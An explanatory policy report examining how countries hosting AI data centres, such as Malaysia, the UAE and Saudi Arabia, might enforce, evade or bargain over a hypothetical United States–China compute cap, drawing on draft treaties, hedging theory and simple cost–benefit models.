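# How countries that host AI data centres would act under a United States–China compute cap

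## What a compute cap is and why host countries matter

A compute cap is an agreed limit on how much computing power developers may use to train AI models, or on how many AI chips anyone may hold without being monitored. No government has signed one. The idea comes from people who worry about very capable AI systems and want to slow their development in a way that lets rival governments verify each other's compliance.

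The United States and China would have to be the main parties to a compute cap, since their companies build the leading AI models. But some of the computing power those companies use is in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India have or are building large data centres that serve foreign companies. How well the cap worked would depend partly on what these five governments did about the chips in their territory.

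### Training, chips and what a cap would limit

To train a large language model, a developer runs huge amounts of text through it and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time until its predictions improve. This would take one chip centuries, so developers run thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes.

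A rough calculation gives a feel for the scale. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip that came into wide use in 2023, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. A large cluster gets perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, because chips sit idle while data moves between them. Ten thousand H100s running for thirty days, or about 2.6 million seconds, therefore perform roughly

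10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

A thousand H100s could do the same work in ten months. Because fewer chips can do the same work given more time, an inspector who knows how many chips a site holds, and how long it has held them, can work out, without looking at any software, the largest run the site could have finished by now. To count other kinds of chip, the inspector needs a common unit. Analysts often use H100-equivalents, and American export rules score each chip by total processing performance (TPP), which is about 15,800 for the H100.

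The main attraction of capping hardware is that chips are easier to count than software. Anyone can copy a program in seconds, at no cost and without leaving a trace. Advanced chips are physical goods that only a handful of companies design, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. They also need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Ten thousand H100s with their servers draw more than ten megawatts, about as much as several thousand American homes, so the local power company will know about them. Still, a few hundred chips fit in a small room, and smugglers can move them in ordinary freight.

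A cap could take either of two forms, and draft treaties set numbers for both. It could limit the FLOP used to train any one model. Checking this requires knowing what chips are being used for, because the same chips can train a model one week and run one for customers the next. Or it could limit how many chips anyone may hold without monitoring, so that anyone with more must register them and admit inspectors. The hard part would then be finding the chips.

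A host country enforcing a limit on runs would have to look into the business of paying customers, who expect confidentiality. A limit on unmonitored chips would require customs checks, a register and site visits, which are closer to what governments already do.

### How computing power crosses a border when no chip does

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a model but cannot buy the chips it needs at home. It rents two thousand H100s in a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, from an operator based in Singapore. Its engineers stay in Shanghai, send their data over the internet, run the training remotely for six weeks and download the finished weights, a file that fits on one hard disk. By the arithmetic above, they have used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. No chip has moved since the operator installed it, so customs officers in Malaysia and China have had nothing to inspect.

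This is remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network without owning or importing them. Most of the world's cloud computing works this way. Under a cap, it is unclear which country's total such chips should count towards, because those in the example have an American designer, a Singaporean owner, a Malaysian address and a Chinese user. If the cap counts chips by location, China's total does not change. If it counts them by user, the relevant facts are in the operator's customer records, which only Malaysia or Singapore has clear legal authority to demand.

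The American government already treats this as a gap in its own controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, tightened its chip restrictions to cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. One power imposes such controls on the other, so a host country that helps to enforce them is taking a side, at least in Beijing's eyes. Under a joint cap, agreed between the United States and China, both powers would publicly ask the host for the same thing. It is less certain that both would want it privately, since each would gain from a little extra capacity that the other did not know about.

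### Host states and the five countries

A host state is a country whose territory holds data centres used largely by foreign companies. Undeclared capacity means chips in a host state that someone makes available to the United States or China beyond what the cap allows, without reporting them. A ministry in the host state could arrange this, knowingly ignore it, or be deceived by a local operator with a false customer list. Washington or Beijing might be unable to tell these three cases apart, though the host's intentions would be very different in each.

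In international relations, hedging means keeping useful ties with two rival powers so as not to depend on either. A hedging state might buy its weapons from one and its telephone networks from the other, and it tries to avoid decisions that would permanently commit it to one side. All five countries hedge to some degree, from rather different positions.

Malaysia's data centres cluster in Johor, across the strait from Singapore. In a few years, Johor's industry grew from very little to one of the largest concentrations in Asia. American cloud companies and Chinese firms both use capacity there, and the United States and China are both among Malaysia's biggest trading partners.

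Singapore is the older hub, but it is short of land and power, and a pause on new data centres from 2019 to 2022 pushed much of the demand across the strait. It also matters because companies that buy chips for use elsewhere often have offices or are billed there.

The United Arab Emirates has cheap energy, very large state investment funds and a national AI company, G42. G42 is working with American partners on a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi planned for five gigawatts of power. American forces use the country's bases, while the Chinese company Huawei has supplied equipment for its mobile networks.

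Saudi Arabia entered the business later, mostly through Humain, a company its sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025 to build data centres and sell computing power. The United States is the country's main arms supplier, and China is its largest trading partner.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon have promised very large data-centre investments in India, though its huge home market makes it a less clear example of a host than the other four countries. India has reason to welcome a limit on Chinese computing because it has a border dispute with China, but it has long refused to join formal alliances and so also has reason to dislike a limit drawn up without it.

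### Three courses open to a host

A host state could enforce the cap by registering the chips on its territory, requiring operators to identify their customers, letting inspectors in and punishing those who cheat. It would have to pay for staff, and it would lose business and offend clients, while most of the benefit would go to the United States, China and the world at large.

A host country could supply undeclared capacity to one or both powers. A cap would make this more tempting, because hidden chips would be worth more once declared ones were scarce. If the host were caught, the injured power could cut off new chips, investment or military help.

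A host country could instead bargain, offering its cooperation in return for a guaranteed supply of chips, a seat in whatever body ran the cap, investment, or an exemption for its own national projects. It could ask for more if it had a lot of capacity or if several countries wanted its cooperation.

Real governments would probably mix these. A host might inspect the giant campuses, which are visible in satellite images, and leave small rented halls alone. It might be strict with one power's companies and lenient with the other's, or spend two years bargaining and then enforce the cap quite faithfully. This mixing makes a host's behaviour hard to interpret. Slow, patchy inspections could mean that the government is holding out for a better offer, hiding something, or short of inspectors and money.

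### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the dialogue and the channel as its seventh item. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also includes both but calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the name Donald Trump prefers. Neither account of the AI agreement mentions chips, computing power or limits on training.

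On the morning of 24 September, Trump said that he expected no moves on guardrails and wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", which he described as China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports a more favourable view from analysts, who said the summit had no major breakthroughs but did create working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

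Before the next meeting, the American side described a slightly fuller agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to a Reuters report carried in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such practices might one day make a cap easier to negotiate, but they would not limit anyone's computing power.

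Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Accounts differ on what they settled about AI. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which it presents as a remark by Xi and not as a joint decision. In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that the two had agreed to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant. Trump also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it, a contrast with Xi that Euronews put in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation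 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Bessent made a more definite claim a day later, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military action that uses AI. AsiaOne reports that he was also pleased with the new chip restrictions and expected remote access to be curtailed. The White House fact sheet on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), begins with the economic gains. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the military pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

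Neither government has agreed to a compute cap, and the public record of these meetings gives little reason to expect one soon. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. However, ABC News also reports that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they were slowing their own development. These slowdowns don't bind other companies, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in his announcement that Chinese firms might pull ahead. A compute cap is one way to create a slowdown that both countries must observe, which would address his concern.

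How the hosts would act therefore depends first on whether the United States and China agree to a cap, and then on its terms, including who pays for inspections, who gets chips and whether the hosts were consulted. A government such as Malaysia's or Saudi Arabia's has no reason to say how it would respond to an offer that nobody has made. Its current actions under American export controls are a response to one power acting against the other, not to the two acting together. The next chance for an offer comes in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne lists tariff cuts and the trade truce as the business left over for that meeting.

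## What draft agreements would require of host countries

No government has published a draft compute cap, so the closest texts come from researchers. The most detailed is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people because it expects such a system to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They accept that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign today, and they call their numbers best guesses. But their draft sets deadlines and quantities for a joint cap, so one can work out what a host country would have to do.

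The draft limits both training runs and chips. Members would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few individuals. It would also make a banned run slow on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

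These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly as much as the hypothetical six-week run in Johor described earlier. Both would be about three times the ban's threshold.

### Finding and moving the chips

If Malaysia joined, it would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it into a site declared to the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the agreement from day to day. Malaysia would also have to submit a register giving the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are linked, and update it at least every 90 days.

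The big campuses in Johor would find it easy to comply, because they could stay where they are, under private ownership, once they had monitoring equipment. A company with fifty H100s in an office in Kuala Lumpur would probably have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them over a network. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous, since cloud customers already work this way. The Malaysian government could find such clusters by checking distributors' sales records, looking for unusual electricity use and interviewing technicians who build data centres. It could also buy chips from their owners, or offer cheap electricity to those who moved them voluntarily.

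After that, anyone who wanted to move AI chips, even within Malaysia, would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for the Technical Body's approval. Broken chips would count as working ones until the Technical Body had certified their destruction. Malaysia also has a large chip testing and packaging industry, and monitors would track new AI chips through its plants.

The 120-day deadline looks hard to meet, and a government that started without a register might well miss it even if it were trying to comply. Scher and colleagues say that locating large data centres could take days or weeks, but that moving smaller clusters could take longer if the declared sites had no room for them. They consider having members declare in stages, with sites of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents declared in the first ten days and those of more than 10,000 in the next thirty. Staging would, however, give a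 government more time to hide chips.

### Inspectors and foreign tenants

Once the chips were in declared sites, Malaysia would have to accept continuous monitoring of how they were used. The draft's list of possible methods includes resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters on power and network traffic. Operators might have to declare what their chips were doing, and the Technical Body could rerun some of the work to check. If the body could not tell whether a cluster was doing banned training, the operator would have to switch the cluster off. The list also includes devices that would let the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, disable chips remotely. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so a host that accepted these devices would be letting those two governments disable chips in data centres on its territory.

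A host country would have to allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice searches of suspected hidden sites. It would have 24 hours to grant access, and during that time officials from other member countries could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The host could object to individual inspectors and would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The draft also settles which governments are responsible when a foreign company uses chips by remote access. It requires each member to stop banned runs by anyone within its jurisdiction, and sets no national totals. Malaysia would therefore be responsible for a run in Johor even if every engineer were in Shanghai. According to the commentary on the draft's research bans, if a company in one country has an employee in a second country who operates chips in a third, all three governments are responsible.

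For a run in the monitored range, the tenant would have to disclose its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the run's FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on-site, would then each have to approve the run in writing. A Chinese firm in Johor would therefore need approval from an American inspector who had checked its code, and an American firm there would need approval from a Chinese inspector. The Malaysian government would report the run but would have no formal role in approving it. Tenants could avoid these requirements by moving to a country outside the agreement, but not by moving to the United States or China, where the same rule would apply.

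The draft has no general rule requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals and finds such a rule in only two. The rule matters less when inspectors can watch the chips directly, though a host might still need one for clusters it had not yet brought into a declared site.

Host countries that joined could keep running existing models for customers, which is a large part of data centres' business. Their losses would come from training and from slower growth, since the council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

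### Terms for countries that stay out

If Malaysia refused to join, members would normally deny it AI chips and the equipment for making them. They would also need authorisation to sell it other advanced chips, which the draft defines broadly enough to include phone and laptop processors. Malaysia has a large electronics industry, so this could hurt it more than losing AI chips. The draft would still let Malaysian companies rent monitored chips in member countries, though the commentary suggests members could ban this too. In a post about countries outside the agreement, MIRI's governance team adds import bans on their AI services and restrictions on materials for their AI supply chains.

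The draft also authorises "protective actions" against anyone credibly suspected of trying to build superintelligence. Members should normally begin with sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy a data centre by military force. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits is an attempt to build one. A host government that let one tenant exceed 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore be treated as a party to such an attempt.

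A host country that joined the agreement could still be the target of protective actions. The voting rules could increase this risk for a host caught between the two powers. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of every council member, so if the United States suspected a site in Johor, Malaysia, of supplying undeclared capacity to China, China could block the inspection. The United States could then take protective action without a vote, because the council reviews such actions only afterwards. Malaysia could try to clear itself by inviting inspectors in, but it could not rely on a challenge inspection to do so.

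A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, either place all its covered clusters in custody that the council approves or make them permanently unusable. Leaving would be so expensive for a host with billions of dollars in data centres that joining would be close to irreversible.

### Would nearly every state join?

Scher and colleagues argue that a coalition including the United States and China could probably attract nearly all other states. They expect governments to sign once they understand the risks. Security guarantees and access to computing would encourage others, and sanctions could pressure the rest to join.

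The argument is strongest on the pressure that the two powers could put on host countries. A hedging state can usually answer a threat from one power by turning to the other, but under a joint cap that both meant to enforce, it would have nobody to turn to for chips. MIRI points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both, as Malaysia and Singapore do. But if one power privately wanted undeclared capacity, it would have a reason to protect the host that supplied it, and the pressure would weaken.

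The prediction that nearly all states would join also depends on how frightened governments are. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the Western powers' alliance with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. In the scenario it describes as plausible, either Washington or Beijing is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Other states' positions range from support to outright hostility, which is hard to reconcile with nearly all of them joining. And if the two powers agreed a cap for a narrower reason, such as to stop each other pulling ahead, host countries would have no common enemy to unite against.

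According to the draft's own commentary, countries with substantial economic and military resources will join only if the agreement suits their interests. India is the clearest example among the five hosts, and it is one of the few states that never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Even where sanctions would get a government to sign, they might not get it to do much work afterwards. A government can join, declare its three largest campuses and assign two officials to find everything else. Scher and colleagues' claim is about membership, and they offer no comparable argument that hosts would enforce the rules energetically after joining.

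Denying chips to countries that refuse to join would also take time to work. MIRI expects non-members' stock to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but a country that already had several hundred thousand could use them for years. In the same post, MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large numbers of chips join. A host would therefore have the most bargaining power just before the agreement took effect, when its data centres were full of chips and it had not yet signed.

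### No vote, lost business and work moved abroad

A host's most obvious objection is that it would have no vote. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the council would consist "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China. Other members could attend some of its discussions by invitation and suggest amendments, but the council could ignore their suggestions. Amendments would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed. Malaysia, for example, might accept a limit of 16 chips and later find that the United States and China had lowered it to eight. Its only formal way to avoid the new limit would be to withdraw from the agreement.

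Scher and colleagues defend the small council on the grounds that fewer members can respond faster and that no agreement would work without the United States and China. They also allow for the council to grow, and expect that it might admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". A host with several gigawatts of data centres could reasonably claim such leverage. Hosts outside the council would be partly compensated because its members would pay for the Technical Body's regular budget, while hosts would pay only for their own enforcement.

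*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, sets much the same technical limits but has a fifteen-seat council instead of a two-member one. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to states elected with regional balance. A simple majority can order a challenge inspection, so neither China nor the United States could block one alone. Every member also has one vote in a general conference. All members would share the budget on a scale based on UN contributions, so a host would pay more than under the two-member version but would have some say in return. It is harder to see why the United States and China would accept this version.

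In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that members could discourage withdrawal by moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Their draft agreement does not include this idea, but adopting it would strengthen host countries a good deal. A country such as Singapore might hold American and Chinese computing power as a kind of security against withdrawal, and both powers would have a reason to keep that country neutral and content.

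The second objection is about money. MIRI accepts that smaller countries may hesitate because monitoring costs more relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity to build on. It also expects firms to lobby against joining if competitors outside the agreement could ignore the rules. It proposes that the founding members pay for most of the early monitoring, that richer members help poorer ones, and that all members get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses. Import bans would protect firms inside the agreement from cheaper services made outside it.

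These offers seem designed for countries with few chips, and would do less for the hosts. Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia are too rich to qualify for much assistance. Access to other countries' clusters is of little use to a government that plans to rent out its own. Such a host would want a guaranteed supply of new chips and of customers allowed to use them. The draft comes closest to offering this by presuming that members may sell AI chips to one another, though the council's power to limit production weakens that presumption.

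The third objection is that members might cheat by moving work to countries outside the agreement. MIRI replies that non-members would soon lack chips, and that members would have to forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host or assist banned research anywhere. Whistleblowers who exposed such schemes could claim asylum. These measures would probably deter a large company with staff and assets in member countries. They would do less to stop a government that was running the scheme itself, particularly in the early years, when a reluctant host still had its old chips.

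### Designs that ask less of a host

Other proposals would let host countries keep large training runs, subject to checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) begins with national rules. A company would notify its government before starting a very large run (10²⁶ FLOP, by the usual threshold at the time of writing), and later rules might also require the government's approval. The largest data centres would report their usage to auditors, who might eventually inspect the sites. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set common standards and check that countries met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries whose rules the AI agency had certified could import advanced chips.

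The scheme would require Malaysia to pass a law, train auditors and satisfy an outside body in exchange for continued imports. The scheme's threshold for scrutiny is a hundred times higher than the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. The agency would also have a duty to spread the benefits of AI, which gives hosts an incentive to take part. The threat to cut off imports is credible because, as Belfield notes, many steps in making AI chips depend on between one and three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has at least six manufacturers.

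Belfield's scheme would be difficult for a hedging state because its chip agreement builds on existing American export controls, and Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation among allies. If China stayed outside, accepting certification would look like joining the American side, and a host that refused could try to buy Chinese chips instead. Chips for Peace, a framework published by LawAI, has a similar problem. It includes a promise to share the benefits of AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out, but the United States and its allies would lead it and could deny chips and cloud computing to non-members. A joint cap would demand more of hosts than either scheme, but they might find it politically easier to accept because they would not have to offend Beijing.

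### Where the technical surveys set sovereignty aside

Recent surveys of enforcement show which of these duties are practical, but mostly assume the host's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, though they acknowledge that these may stop enforcement before any technical limit does. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what would happen after someone found a violation.

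Inspectors' legal access and whom they work for are central matters for a host country. It may need to change national law before inspectors can enter private premises. Its cabinet might accept UN-style inspectors but refuse American ones, or accept both and lose the next election as a result.

Host countries' consent matters because satellites alone cannot reliably find smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find those with more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is hiding them. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 nothing visible from outside identifies the site. Other methods can help with smaller sites, but the host decides whether surveillance aircraft may fly and whether investigators may see the power company's records.

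Better hardware might eventually reduce the dependence on on-site inspections. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty mechanisms and finds that those most useful for treaties, such as counters inside the chip that record how much computing it has done, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that such counters would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A cap would therefore rely heavily on inspections for most of its first decade. Ansari also lists sovereignty concerns among the main threats to hardware-level governance.

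The draft by Scher and colleagues requires members to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. That threshold is about six hundred times smaller than the smallest cluster satellites can reliably detect. The two thousand chips in the Johor example are over the threshold but too few for satellites to detect reliably. Foreign intelligence services might learn of them through an informant or a sales record, but the Malaysian authorities would be much better placed to find them if they were willing to look.

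## Models of how a host country would choose

Whether the Malaysian authorities would look for cheating depends on how they expect Washington and Beijing to respond. Two theories help here, although neither is about compute caps. One explains how smaller Asian states have dealt with the rise of China, and the other explains how the United States came to use banking and internet networks for coercion. Neither theory gives the cost of cheating, but a simple calculation can estimate it.

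### Hedging as insurance

For decades, theorists of international relations gave a small state facing a rising power two choices. It could balance, by arming itself and finding allies against that power, or bandwagon, by accepting a subordinate place in return for profit or safety. Kuik Cheng-Chwee, a Malaysian political scientist, observed that most of China's neighbours did neither. His *Rising Dragon, Crouching Tigers?* (2008) describes their behaviour as hedging. A hedging government adopts policies that offset one another, so that no single outcome ruins it. While relations with the big power are good, it trades, draws that power into regional institutions and perhaps defers to it on a few questions. It also keeps on good terms with rival powers and maintains some military ties in case relations turn bad.

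Malaysia and Singapore both hedged, but differently. Malaysia sided with China on several diplomatic questions, such as excluding outsiders from disputes over the South China Sea. Singapore refused to go that far. About three-quarters of its people are ethnically Chinese, and its larger neighbours, Malaysia and Indonesia, would have distrusted it had it looked like a Chinese outpost. In 1989, when the United States seemed likely to lose its bases in the Philippines, Singapore offered American forces the use of its own. The two countries might therefore respond quite differently to the same cap.

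In Kuik's *Explaining Hedging* (2024), whether a government hedges depends on whether it is certain who its main threat is and whether it has a protector it can rely on. A government sure of both will balance, joining the protector against the threat. If it is sure of the threat but has no protector, it will give way to the threat to stay safe. If it has a reliable protector and faces no serious threat, it will side with the protector for profit. A government unsure of both will hedge.

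Malaysia learned from Britain that a protector can withdraw. After independence in 1957, it relied on a defence agreement with Britain, its former ruler, but in 1968 Britain decided to withdraw its forces from the region. In 1971 the agreement was replaced by a looser arrangement whose members promised only to consult one another, and Malaysia has avoided alliances since.

Rivalry can also be useful to a small state. Kuik argues in *Actively Choosing Not to Choose* (2026) that rival powers press smaller states to take sides, but in peacetime also compete for their support. If so, a host would welcome both American cloud companies and Chinese tenants, and enforce each power's rules just well enough to keep that power's goodwill. Enforcement would likely be patchy, with little open defiance.

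Some analysts doubt that host countries can stay neutral. Kuik's *Assessing Hedging in Trump 2.0* (2026) reports that some observers consider Malaysia's neutrality finished because of the terms of its October 2025 trade agreement with the United States. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues more broadly that non-alignment is harder than in the Cold War because trade, technology and finance now bind states so closely. In February 2026 the London think tank Chatham House recommended that many middle powers commit fully to the United States or China in return for guaranteed access to AI. A host that took this advice would probably enforce its patron's rules strictly and the other power's rules as little as it dared.

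### Who controls the key points of a network

Hedging theory explains how a host might use the rivalry between two powers, but not how much power the host itself has. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, which gives power to the governments with authority over those hubs. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank could hardly do international business without it.

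A government with authority over a hub can use it to watch others, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut them out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs suitable laws and agencies as well as territory. The European Union hosted SWIFT's headquarters, but its financial regulation was so fragmented that the EU could control SWIFT only when all its members agreed on sanctions. The United States could collect huge amounts of information from the internet but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off from it.

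The clearest chokepoints in AI are chip design and manufacture, and none of the five hosts controls them. Many countries can build data centres if they have land, electricity and permission to buy chips. Hosting is more like the oil market, which Farrell and Newman cite as too diversified to have a single point of control. Closing every data centre in Johor could do great damage to Malaysia's economy, but American and Chinese companies would eventually find space elsewhere.

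A host's bargaining power comes from the information it can collect. Malaysian officials can demand customer records, read electricity meters and enter buildings, and under a cap both the United States and China would want to know what they found. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting one's position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A host could do this on a small scale by sharing its information selectively. Farrell and Newman also allow that states without major hubs may still be disruptive, as a host might be if it simply neglected to inspect.

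### When hidden capacity would pay

Suppose a government is deciding whether to supply undeclared capacity. Let q be its extra gain each year, p the chance in any year that the injured power finds out, and L the total loss in chips, investment and military help if it does. On average the risk costs p × L a year, so cheating pays if

q > p × L,

or, equivalently, if p is less than q ÷ L.

The amounts and probabilities that follow are invented. If the host earns $2 billion a year from cheating (q) and would lose $40 billion if caught (L), cheating pays only if the yearly chance of being caught (p) is below 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, the host would cheat for an average of twenty years before the injured power caught it, and would earn $40 billion in that time, just enough to cover the loss.

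A great power could shield the host by buying the exports its rival stops buying and replacing the loans its rival cancels. If this cut the host's loss from being caught (L) to $10 billion, the limit on the annual chance of being caught (p) would rise to 20 per cent. At that limit, the host would expect to be caught after five years and would still break even. Protection can therefore make cheating worthwhile even for a government that expects to be caught.

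A large q tends to raise p, because it requires many chips. Suppose scarcity under a cap raised the rent of a hidden H100 to $20 an hour, far above the ordinary price. One chip would bring in about $175,000 a year, so an income of $2 billion would require more than 11,000 chips, which is around the size at which satellites can reliably find a data centre. The host could spread the chips over a dozen smaller sites, but each would need technicians, any of whom might reveal the secret.

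The terms of the cap also affect the host's calculation. A host with a thriving declared industry has a lot to lose, so L is large. A very strict cap would shrink that industry and make hidden chips more valuable, which would increase the temptation to cheat unless inspections also improved.

### American controls that China opposes

At present, a host that lets Chinese firms use restricted chips offends only Washington. China does not want to expose the arrangement, so American agencies must discover it themselves, which keeps p low. If Washington punishes the host, Beijing has a reason to reduce the host's losses, because other hosts will notice how it treats a government that helped it. Ties with China that the host kept as a hedge therefore make evasion less risky, since Chinese help might reduce L from $40 billion towards $10 billion.

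China could not replace everything a host got from the United States, however. Barath Harithas, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put Huawei's AI chips one to two generations behind Nvidia's in *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). He also expected China to keep most of its limited output for itself. A host that had built its plans around Nvidia chips would still lose heavily if Washington cut it off. Such a government might tolerate small leaks but police its largest campuses carefully, since a scandal there could stop deliveries to the whole country.

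### A joint cap that both powers enforce

If both powers wanted the cap to work, the host would have to hide a cluster from two intelligence services. Suppose each has a 4 per cent chance a year of finding it. With only one service looking, the risk is below the host's 5 per cent limit, so the host would expect to gain by cheating. With two working independently, the chance that at least one finds the cluster is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8 per cent, and the host would expect to lose by cheating even if L stays at $40 billion. L would probably rise, because both powers would punish the host. The host's gain would probably fall, since neither government would be a customer, though private developers or other countries might still be willing to pay.

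Hedging would be of little use to a host country under the cap. The host would be certain of the threat and have no protector against it, and in Kuik's scheme a government in that position yields. The United States and the Soviet Union put smaller states in a similar position when they cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Campbell (2026), a former American ambassador, sketches four possible futures for the region in 2035 in *US Policy towards Southeast Asia under the Trump Administration*. Two involve a "G2 concert", a bargain in which the United States and China settle matters between themselves. In the bleaker of the two, they write the rules and other countries see little option but to obey. Campbell quotes Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, who said that grass suffers when elephants fight and also "when elephants make love". She intended these futures as extremes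 and thought it too early to tell whether a concert was forming. A compute cap would cover only one subject, so the two powers might enforce it together while still competing for a host's favour over ports, minerals or arms sales.

### A joint cap that one power wants to break

Suppose China signs the cap and then looks for hidden computing power abroad. The United States might do the same. A secret cluster inside China would be hard to explain if American inspectors found it, but China could blame one in Johor on a dishonest operator. As a council member under the MIRI draft, China could block a challenge inspection and warn the host about what inspectors already suspected. Both p and L would fall, and the host's ties with China would become useful for evasion again. Those ties might be worth more than under American controls alone, because hidden chips would be scarcer.

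This arrangement is weak because China's promise of protection would have to be secret. If the United States exposed the cluster, China could not openly defend the host without drawing attention to its own role, and might prefer to join in the punishment. If the host thinks there is an even chance that China will keep its word, the host's expected loss is $25 billion, halfway between $10 billion and $40 billion, and the limit on p falls from 20 per cent to 8 per cent. A government that remembers 1968 might put the odds of protection even lower, or demand its reward in advance.

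The host would also have to work out whether China wanted to cheat. A Chinese company asking for unreported chips might have Beijing's approval, or might be acting alone, in which case nobody would protect the host. The request could also be a test. This uncertainty would probably make hosts cautious in the first years of a cap. If they came to believe that one power was cheating with other hosts and getting away with it, they would become less cautious.

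### Bargaining over enforcement

A host that did not want to cheat could still threaten not to enforce the cap unless the United States and China paid it. The two powers would believe the threat only if the host would be better off carrying it out than giving in. Suppose enforcement costs a host $1 billion a year in inspectors and lost customers. If openly refusing would bring sanctions that cost it $3 billion a year, the powers can expect it to give in. If refusing would cost it only $500 million a year, the threat is credible, and the powers would have to pay the host at least $500 million a year to make enforcement worthwhile. The host can ask for more, up to what its cooperation is worth to them.

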